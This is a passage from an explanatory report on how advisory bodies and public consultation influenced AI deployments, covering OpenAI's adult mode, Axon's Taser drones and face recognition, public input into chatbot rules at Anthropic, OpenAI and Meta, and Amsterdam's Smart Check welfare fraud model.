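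Publicity may have given the warning more influence than it had in the meeting. The Journal revealed it in mid-March, and OpenAI shelved adult mode within about two weeks. Investors were already worried about the company's reputation, and "sexy suicide coach" was a damaging phrase from one of its own advisers. If OpenAI had launched the feature and a user had come to harm, lawyers could have pointed out that the council had predicted it. This explanation is a guess, because the published accounts do not say that the Journal's article changed anyone's mind. It would be consistent with the history of AlphaFold 3, where a public letter succeeded after a reviewer's private requests for the code had failed.

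Even without the council, OpenAI would probably have delayed adult mode, because it could not yet filter out illegal content or reliably recognise minors. The advisers more plausibly helped turn another short delay into an indefinite one.

OpenAI had discussed scrapping the project altogether, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, but it does not seem to have done so. In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that OpenAI had neither cancelled adult mode nor set a launch date, and that ChatGPT still restricted explicit sexual content.

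Meanwhile, in August, OpenAI began moving users it judged to be under 18 into a stricter version of ChatGPT, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*. Two months later, the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens were not working as promised, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. These findings support the council's doubts about keeping minors away from unsuitable material, although the group did not test adult mode.

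### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Advisers to Axon, which makes the Taser and many police body cameras, had a similar dispute with its management in 2022. Axon's AI ethics board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. That spring, after more than a year of study, they voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. According to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), police would have used the drones only where doing so might let them avoid firing a gun. The board knew Axon might run the trial anyway, so it also specified the controls a responsible trial would need.

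On 2 June, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, with AI surveillance to activate them. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Axon had heard the board's advice on the small trial but bypassed it on this plan, whereas OpenAI had at least briefed its council before going ahead with its work.

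Nine members announced their resignation on 6 June, and Axon paused the project at about the same time. Balsamo (2022), in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, reported that the pause followed the resignations. Futurism suggested that Axon had already backed down and that this was not enough to keep the members. The digital rights group EFF had urged people to challenge Smith in a public discussion on Reddit. Either way, the board's vote had not prevented Axon from announcing the project, and Axon paused it only after the dispute became public.

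The pause was also temporary. By April 2023 Axon was again describing robots with less-lethal weapons as a long-term possibility, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. Axon had not yet shipped a Taser drone to any customer.

### Influence without a veto

Axon's board had more success on less dramatic questions. The members who resigned said they had helped persuade the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support laws on licence plate readers. They also valued seeing what Axon was considering building, because they could warn the public and lawmakers while there was still time to act. An advisory body with the right to publish its views can therefore be useful even when the company rejects its advice. When OpenAI announced its council, it promised to share what comes out of the work, but did not promise members a right to publish their own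 conclusions.

Resigning in protest attracts attention, but advisers can do it only once, and they lose their access when they do. In January 2023, when Axon no longer had any obligation to consult them, the former Axon members published a report on Taser drones. They recommended standards for accuracy and safety, approval by local lawmakers, and a rule that a human must always decide whether to use force.

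Axon had also replaced them with a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it announced in September 2022. The council, led by an Axon executive vice president, advises on "a limited number of products per year." A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the new council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that wanted Axon to give up the drones, complained that Smith still would not commit to following the new council's advice.

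Ryan Calo, a law professor who had served on the old board, concluded that ethics needs law "to be a backstop". An advisory body can find a problem and argue for a solution, but it cannot make a company keep a promise after the company changes its mind or replaces its advisers.

### Face recognition in Edmonton

Axon's clearest concession to its board eventually ran into this difficulty. In 2019 the board found face recognition "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras", and Axon agreed not to add it. The board deserves some of the credit, but Biometric Update noted that Smith had already said the previous August that the technology was not accurate enough. The board went further than Smith and also found problems with three narrower uses, including matching faces against a small "most wanted" list.

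The board wanted the technology to become far more accurate and to perform equally well across races, genders and other groups before it was used, but did not ask for a permanent ban. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* quotes these conditions and argues that they miss part of the problem, because even accurate face recognition could turn body-worn cameras from a tool for holding police to account into one for mass surveillance.

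In December 2025, Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with up to 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that the system looked for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and another 724 with serious warrants. Officers did not learn of any matches while on patrol, because the police planned to analyse the results later at the station. Searching for about 7,000 people is still a much broader use than the small one that had troubled the board in 2019.

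Smith said that face recognition had "become significantly more accurate", which was the board's first condition. But Axon also acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Axon stressed that the trial was research into how the technology performed and what safeguards it needed, and "not a launch". That distinction matters less to a passer-by whose face the camera scans than to a customer deciding whether to buy the cameras.

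Friedman, who no longer had a position at Axon, called on the company to publish its evaluations and said neither the police nor a vendor should make such a decision alone. Temitope Oriola, a criminologist at the University of Alberta, said the police had a sometimes "frosty" relationship with the city's Indigenous and Black residents, and that it was unclear whether the technology would improve matters.

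Alberta did have a legal backstop of the kind Calo wanted, but it worked slowly. The police sent their privacy assessment to the province's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, on 2 December, the day they announced the trial, and started using the cameras the next day. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reported that McLeod said they should have obtained her approval first, while the police said a trial did not require it. A fault then stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks of testing, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. In April 2026, after the trial had ended, Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that the city's police commission had no objections and that McLeod was still reviewing the project.

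## Public input on how chatbots behave: Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's well-being council objected to ChatGPT offering erotica at all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have also consulted the general public about how a chatbot should behave, for example when someone asks it for a political speech. A company can act on such advice after pre-training, because fine-tuning and written instructions both change how the model behaves.

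### From opinions to behaviour

Outsiders could supply the preferences that guide ordinary fine-tuning, but a company needs a great many of them, and a preference does not include the reason for it. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles instead. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using a principle and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model applies the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and these choices guide another round of training.

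Anthropic calls the set of principles a constitution. To change the model's behaviour, it can edit the constitution and repeat these steps without redoing the pre-training. Members of the public can write a constitution themselves. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, steering a model through written principles "opened up the possibility" of training one on a collectively designed constitution.

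A company can also give a model instructions to read before each conversation, which requires no training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for its models, ranks instructions by authority to determine which a model should follow when they conflict. Some of OpenAI's own rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users can override. For instance, the chatbot should not normally insult people, but it may mock a user who asks it to.

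Changing a model's rules does not guarantee that its behaviour will change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that training may not yet reflect a new rule, and that a model may not follow the rules in situations its training did not cover.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the two organizations sought a sample of adults roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an open-source website for large consultations, to vote on existing rules or add new ones for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each.

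Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the groups agreed on most statements. Anthropic kept the statements that had support in both groups, merged those that overlapped, and reworded them as principles for training. About half the ideas in the resulting constitution were also in the one Anthropic had written for its chatbot, Claude. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

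Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the paper on the experiment, reports that the public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions, such as age and religion. The two performed equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe the matter positively rather than refuse.

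The experiment therefore showed that a company could train a model on rules from the public without making it noticeably worse. But it was research, and there is no sign that Anthropic sold access to the model trained on those rules.

One of the public's ideas did reach a product. In March 2024 Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) announced a new principle in Claude's constitution encouraging respect for disability rights, and gave the public exercise as its source. This is good evidence of influence, because Anthropic had already published Claude's earlier principles, the public's request is on record, and the company connected the new principle to that request. It is much harder to tell how much one principle among dozens changed Claude's answers.

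The exercise also differed from consulting disabled people. A representative sample of 1,000 adults includes some disabled people, but they have no more say than anyone else about a rule that mainly affects them. This rule succeeded because people in general supported it, so a rule that mattered a great deal to a small group but annoyed the majority would have failed.

### From a public vote to expert advice

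In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long constitution that explains its reasons. It now uses this document at several stages of training. For this training, Claude writes practice conversations and answers that fit the constitution, and ranks possible answers.

Anthropic sought feedback on the draft from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. For later versions of the document, it expects to ask people in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. It did not say what had happened to the disability principle, and it mentioned no new survey of the public. The change of format may partly explain the lack of a survey, because a thousand people can easily vote on a list of one-sentence rules but not on a long argument whose parts depend on one another.

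In May of that year, Anthropic said it had also been talking with people from religious, philosophical and cultural communities about the moral formation of AI. It said the work was at an early stage and hoped the conversations "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains Claude to have, and the behaviours it chooses to test. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* noted that such values had received little outside input until recently, and raised the question of whether consulting theologians was a sign of humility or of an industry improvising its ethics.

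Theologians can explain what their tradition teaches about grief or the end of life, but they are expert advisers, and many believers who talk to Claude may disagree with them.

### OpenAI checks its rules against a crowd

OpenAI began with its own rules and looked for where people disagreed with them. By February 2025 it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some changes to that month's version of the Model Spec. It published the results of another exercise in August.

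For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write their comments in their own language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each participant saw 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

In one request, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Other requests were about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy and what economic advantages polygyny had in rural Senegal.

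OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement does not show that the public approves of the Model Spec. The participants had not seen it, and the ranker had to interpret rules that left a lot open. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from preferences the ranker had already learned.

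OpenAI looked for new rules in two ways. In one, a model analysed the disagreements, proposed changes and tested whether they made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automatic method missed, but no researcher could read the comments of a million people.

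Staff then weighed the proposals internally against safety policy, changes already under way, and risks that the participants could not see.

### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI distinguished clarifications, which make an existing principle clearer, from changes to a principle. It also warned that it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in its order of authority. The table shows three of its decisions. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, gives the old and new wording of the change OpenAI adopted, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same three outcomes.

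| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its topic | Adopted | The old wording was unclear |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused | It could enable individual targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product work |

The new political wording was in the Model Spec by October 2025. A user can ask for a speech in favour of any candidate, as long as the speech does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The old version had already allowed general persuasion on the same condition, so this was a modest change.

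OpenAI has a strong reason for refusing tailored persuasion. In a Model Spec example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the chatbot to change his mind about a candidate. The chatbot may give him general arguments for the other side, but it must not build a case around his circumstances. If it did, anyone could get a message aimed at such a man by pretending to be him. A participant comparing four answers to a sincere father would have had little reason to consider that risk.

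Participants' support for erotica matched what OpenAI already wanted. Many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, and the company had been exploring how to offer one. There is therefore little reason to credit the survey for Altman's announcement of adult mode in October 2025. The October Model Spec still banned erotica in most contexts.

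OpenAI admitted that participants had judged such answers in isolation, without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. The well-being council later raised both risks, so the public and the experts reached opposite conclusions after considering different questions. If OpenAI had told participants that its age checks might let in some minors, their views might have been closer to the experts'.

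The participants may also have influenced a rule on suicide. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the model should be supportive when someone only hints at wanting to die, as OpenAI's researcher thought people would want. But the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI in August, which gave the company a separate, pressing reason to write such a rule.

OpenAI's records are better than those in most disputes over a release. Outsiders can compare dated versions of the rules, and the company published the participants' responses for other researchers to study. But the best-documented change only made a sentence about political speeches clearer. Feedback on Voice Engine may have kept out 90 developers, but that feedback is undocumented.

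### The participants' own criteria

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers returned to the 2025 survey to find out why people had preferred some answers to others. Participants had rated six prewritten criteria for each request, from "avoid this" at −10 to "do this" at +10, and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 requests in *CoVal*. They also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per request.

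For the request about not hiring women, one criterion called for a clear moral objection to discrimination, and another for a neutral tone that did not scold the manager. Both had positive ratings, but the shorter version includes neither. Under that version, the model should warn of the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the benefits of having women in leadership, and not encourage advertising for men only. Most people could probably accept that, but it does not settle whether the chatbot should tell the manager that he is wrong. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the participants' dominant views.

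Polis has a similar weakness, because it favours statements that opposing groups can both accept. With either method, the company still has to make the decisions that divide people most. One advantage of Polis is that its users vote on each other's suggestions. In OpenAI's survey, only the participant who proposed a new criterion rated it, so a good idea could not gather support from the others.

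The researchers tested the criteria on 982 people, who ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about three-quarters of the time, so they predict a group's preferences fairly well but an individual's poorly. Hitzig and colleagues offer the criteria as a way to examine models and debate trade-offs, not as OpenAI's views.

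In March OpenAI explained how it decides on changes to the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI said that many changes had come from public feedback, including surveys, comment forms and published criticism. Changes also come from problems that staff notice, new safety policies and new products.

### Meta's Community Forums

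Meta has given participants more time to think in its Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab's associate director describes the forums in *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025). The organisers recruit representative samples in several countries and give participants briefing materials. Participants then talk in small groups and question experts and policymakers. Two forums on chatbots and AI agents brought together 1,500 people from six countries, including Brazil, Germany and India.

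The method comes from deliberative polling, in which organisers ask participants the same questions before and after a discussion. The difference between the answers shows how opinions change when people have learned about a subject and heard others' views. The method would have suited OpenAI's question about erotica, because a briefing could have covered the risks to children.

Siu reports one theme from both forums, that people were open to various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed. Siu does not say how much opinions changed during the discussions, or name any Meta product that changed as a result. The finding would also be hard to trace in a product, because it leaves Meta so much choice in how to inform people. Meta could put a prominent notice in every conversation or a sentence in its terms of service, and claim either way to have informed them.

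Siu wrote the article after Reuters revealed in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta had consulted 1,500 people about chatbots in general, while a small group of its staff wrote the detailed rules in private. The reporter's questions had a clearer effect on this rule than the two international forums did, though many participants would surely have objected to it if they had seen it.

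Siu, whose laboratory organises such events, believes that deliberation makes people better informed and better able to weigh trade-offs, but concedes that voluntary experiments are not enough. The laboratory also announced a forum on AI agents for autumn 2025 with several companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. If competitors consult the same people, outsiders could compare how each company responds.

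### Who writes the questions

In all these exercises, the company decided what to ask, either alone or with a partner it had chosen. Anthropic let participants propose any rule they liked, but only for a chatbot it had already decided to offer. OpenAI drew chatbot requests from parts of the Model Spec that it considered open to opinion, including those on fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation, and used a model to write the answers. Participants could rank four answers to a request, but they could not expect OpenAI to count the view that chatbots should stay out of a whole area of life or that OpenAI should earn its money differently.

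OpenAI accepts that its selection of requests shaped the feedback. It can also use its narrow questions as a reason to set that feedback aside. The company designed the survey to ask about single chatbot answers, then observed that people had not considered effects on society. It concluded that larger changes needed more deliberation and expert input, which may well be true.

A company could reply that it acts on narrow questions because its staff can carry out the answers. A preference for one answer over three others points to a particular sentence, so it is easier to turn into a rule than "be kinder." That reply has some merit, since Meta's broad discussions produced advice that is hard to connect with any decision.

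Anthropic's experience suggests, however, that the form of the answers matters more than how narrow the question is. Anthropic asked the most open question of the three companies, letting participants suggest anything, and the answers led to a new principle for Claude. OpenAI's narrower questions led to a clarification. Anthropic could use the answers because participants had written short rules, which its training method needed. Companies could therefore ask open questions and still get usable answers, as long as they request them in a form that fits the document they mean to change.

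The companies could also check whether they had understood what participants told them. OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, and said it could be sure of their views only by going back to ask. It was able to reach them, since 685 of the original participants returned for the 2026 study to rank more answers.

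## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a citizens' council advises against a welfare fraud model

In late 2021 Amsterdam's welfare department presented a council of citizens with a model for deciding which benefit applications to investigate. The council advised the city to stop using the model, whereas the companies that surveyed the public about chatbots did not ask whether they should offer one. Amsterdam changed the model instead of dropping it, tried it on real applicants, and ended the project in November 2023, 20 months after the advice.

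### What the model did

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) in 2019. At the time, a caseworker reviewed every welfare application and could pass suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

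The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications that had errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, and that the city aimed to keep people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, and save the city €2.4 million a year.

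The model learned from 3,400 past investigations which details of an application tended to go with errors. It used 15 data points, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It calculated a score from these and labeled any application above 0.56 as needing investigation. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see which data led to the label.

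Employees, not the label, determined whether anyone received a benefit. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry on Smart Check, describes three steps that followed the label. One employee checked whether the application needed investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated it and gave advice, and a third made the decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged.

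Welfare recipients had reason to be wary of such a model. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors.

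### The advice to stop

The Participation Council consisted of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. It advised the city on work and income, whether or not the city had asked. Some members received benefits themselves, and one, Anke van der Vliet, had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the late 1970s. The council was therefore much closer to an affected group than OpenAI's well-being council.

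Goelzer (2024) described the consultation in *Slimme Check*, written for the city's research platform, Open Research Amsterdam. At the end of 2021, the development team explained the model's purpose, its data, the bias analysis done so far and how staff would use it. Council members asked questions and then took time to deliberate. Van der Vliet recalled that they wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Two more meetings did not persuade them.

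In March 2022 the council formally advised the city that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It gave three reasons, and the table lists them next to what the city did before or during the pilot.

| The council's ground for stopping | What the city did |
|---|---|
| Treating year of birth and some other variables as signs of fraud was discriminatory | Removed age and other variables that could introduce bias |
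| Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate | Used fewer variables and took more care to show responsible use of data |
| The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control | Published an entry in the Algorithm Register, told applicants about the model, and informed city councillors in March 2023 |

There is good evidence that the council changed the design. The version it saw used year of birth, the council specifically objected to that variable, and the later version left it out. Both the city and the journalists credit the council's feedback. The team might have removed age anyway, because the recent scandals had made such variables hard to defend. Changing the model was also fairly easy, because a team with only 3,400 past cases can drop a variable and retrain.

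Removing variables did not address the council's second objection. The council pointed out that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. This roughly matches the city's figures, since caseworkers flagged about 7% of cases and more than half of investigations found nothing. Even with perfectly fair variables, the city would still have had to process every applicant's data to find the few fraudulent applications.

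Other bodies approved the project, including the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. But the objection about proportionality was a reasoned argument that did not depend on emotion. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association also had a practical worry that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and make mistakes harder to correct.

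The council stopped taking part after six months. The city carried on without its support.

### How correcting one bias produced another

In May 2022, two months after the advice, the city tested the model on about a year's worth of recent applications. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center article reports that it was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

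None of the model's 15 data points recorded nationality or gender. But other details can act as proxies for them if, for example, people from one group tend to have moved house more often. So leaving out sensitive variables, as the council's first objection implied the city should, was not enough to prevent the discrimination the council feared.

The team tried to correct the bias against non-Western applicants by reweighting the past cases used in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those of Western applicants and less to those of non-Western applicants. It did the reverse among cases where nothing was wrong. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and the details that non-Western applicants tended to share. In new tests, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of both groups and seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

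However, the groups were equal only by the measure the city had chosen, which was the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives figures for the first model that show how much the choice matters:

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of every 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of every 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
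| Wrongly flagged, out of every 100 people flagged | 40 | 33 |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, in the second row, but unfair to Dutch applicants by the measure in the third row, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Both measures are reasonable. The city preferred its own because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

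Closing the gap in wrongful flags tends to widen the gap in how often flags are correct. To wrongly flag fewer non-Dutch applicants, the model has to flag fewer of the doubtful cases among them. The flags that remain are on the clearest cases, so they are correct even more often, while flags on Dutch applicants are not. This happened when the city reweighted its data. The trade-off is mathematically unavoidable if one group's applications really do need investigation more often than the other's. In the city's data they did, but city staff had decided which applications needed investigation, and the city admitted that these decisions were partly subjective.

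Reweighting also increased the model's bias against full-time parents, which the city had not checked for. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, full-time parents were more likely than others to be flagged even before the correction. The bias probably grew because the model relied more on other details once those linked to nationality counted for less, and some of these other details were more common among parents.

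### The live pilot

The city then used the model on real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, but Lighthouse Reports says it started in June. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. Çapkurt is a legal scholar at Leiden University and vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, which had approved the project.

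Applicants could refuse to let the model process their data, but none did. This is weak evidence that they approved of the model, because someone who urgently needs money may well worry that opting out of a fraud check will look suspicious.

The model flagged about a quarter of the applications, although the city had built it to reduce investigations. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants. Before the pilot, caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

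| Who or what selected the applications | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applications, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. That would explain why the model flagged too many applications, and the city could have raised the threshold. But a low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected when the model was used on a different set of applicants, but nobody has shown that this was the cause.

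The city and the journalists disagree about whether the model worked. The city's final evaluation found that it selected applications more effectively than the manual process and with fewer false alarms. The journalists found that it led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding the right cases. The model replaced manual selection during the pilot, so Lighthouse Reports had no manual results from the same months for comparison. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. The staff could not exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier results.

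### The decision to end it

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, was an expert adviser to the city. He first saw the plan for Smart Check in February 2023 and wrote to officials criticising its premise. He argued that reweighting might make the model fairer to migrants in general, but that it could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and the city would struggle to detect this. He also doubted that a government should judge citizens by predictions drawn from past behaviour, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

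In early November 2023, after the pilot, de Zwart formally recommended that the city stop the project. He said the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) for social affairs, announced he was ending the project. De Zwart had held much the same view in February, so the pilot's results explain the timing better than his arguments do. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to improve the model.

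The elected city council discussed the matter only afterwards. Open Research Amsterdam dates a committee meeting on the final evaluation to February 2023, but this must mean February 2024, because the evaluation was finished in December 2023. The alderman sent the council a letter about it on 23 January 2024. The parties GroenLinks and D66 then asked for a technical session, which took place in March. On 17 April the council agreed with the alderman's decision. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the project in autumn 2024, but the organisation's account of its methods gives late November 2023.

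Groot Wassink's reason was that the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the city should have decided how much bias was acceptable. The city did not hold its caseworkers to that standard when it went back to the manual process, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

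Van der Vliet replied that her group had always said the existing system discriminated. She and other advocates had wanted the city to focus on benefits that kept up with the cost of living, less paperwork and more trust in recipients. Ending Smart Check gave them none of these. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Changing a design and stopping a project

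The city and its critics describe the consultation differently. Open Research Amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played "a crucial role" in the model's development. It adds that the city council's concerns, which "also reflected those of the Participatieraad" (Participation Council), ultimately led to the end of the project. The journalists emphasise that the city ran the pilot despite sharp criticism from the people the model would assess.

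The city's claim is fair about the design, since the council got variables removed, but much weaker as an explanation of why the project ended. The development team already knew it would have to cancel Smart Check if it could not correct the bias, so the pilot's results would probably have been enough to end the project without the council's advice. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have continued despite that advice. The council may still have made the alderman's decision easier. He said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm, and a written warning from welfare recipients would have strengthened that criticism. But no published document shows that this influenced him.

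The critics are right that the city set aside the council's main request until the pilot failed. But the team met council members three times and acted on part of what they said, so the city did not ignore the council. The city can also argue that it needed a pilot, because its tests had suggested that the reweighted model was fair and accurate, and only live use showed otherwise.

That defence works only against the council's first objection, however. A pilot can show whether a model is biased, but not whether it is proportionate to process every applicant's data to find errors in a few applications. The council had said in March 2022 that it was not, and a successful pilot would not have refuted that. The pilot also put real applicants at risk, including women whom the model wrongly flagged.

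The two requests also needed decisions from different people. A development team can remove a variable on its own, and has good reason to, because this improves the model and makes it easier to defend. But the team is a poor judge of whether its own project should exist. In a city, that is a political question, yet councillors learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council had advised against it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city council was "being informed" and had no real say. If councillors had publicly debated the advice as soon as it was given, they might still have approved the pilot, but they would have had to answer the objection.

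Changing a model's design can even make the project harder to stop. After the team removed age from the model, it could say that citizens had helped improve it, although those citizens did not want such a model at all. The city lists Smart Check among its examples of citizen participation and calls the council's contribution "valuable input".

### What replaced the Participation Council

The city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council on 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the alderman ended Smart Check, and the city council agreed on 24 January 2024. The official decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), bases the abolition on an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly. It does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the city abolished the Participation Council because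 of its advice. In the meantime, the city planned to consult organisations that represented welfare recipients.

A year later, the city council created a successor, the Participation Act Advisory Council. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), it has 6 to 12 members and can give advice whether or not the city asks for it. The city must supply information in good time and expressly weigh any advice that arrives by the deadline, but does not have to follow it. Members normally have six weeks to respond to a request and can extend this once, by up to four weeks. The old council took longer than that over Smart Check. Its meetings began in autumn 2021, and its advice came in March 2022.

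The city at first reserved the seats for welfare recipients and representatives of their organisations. In October 2025 it opened the council to former recipients and people with relevant expertise, but aimed to keep at least six seats for the original groups, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). Experts could help members question a technical team, but recipients might then hold a smaller share of the seats.

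Former members of the Participation Council cannot join the new council, because the city wants to give other people a turn. The new council can still consult them, and it would have good reason to do so on a model like Smart Check.

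## French works councils: courts that suspend workplace AI

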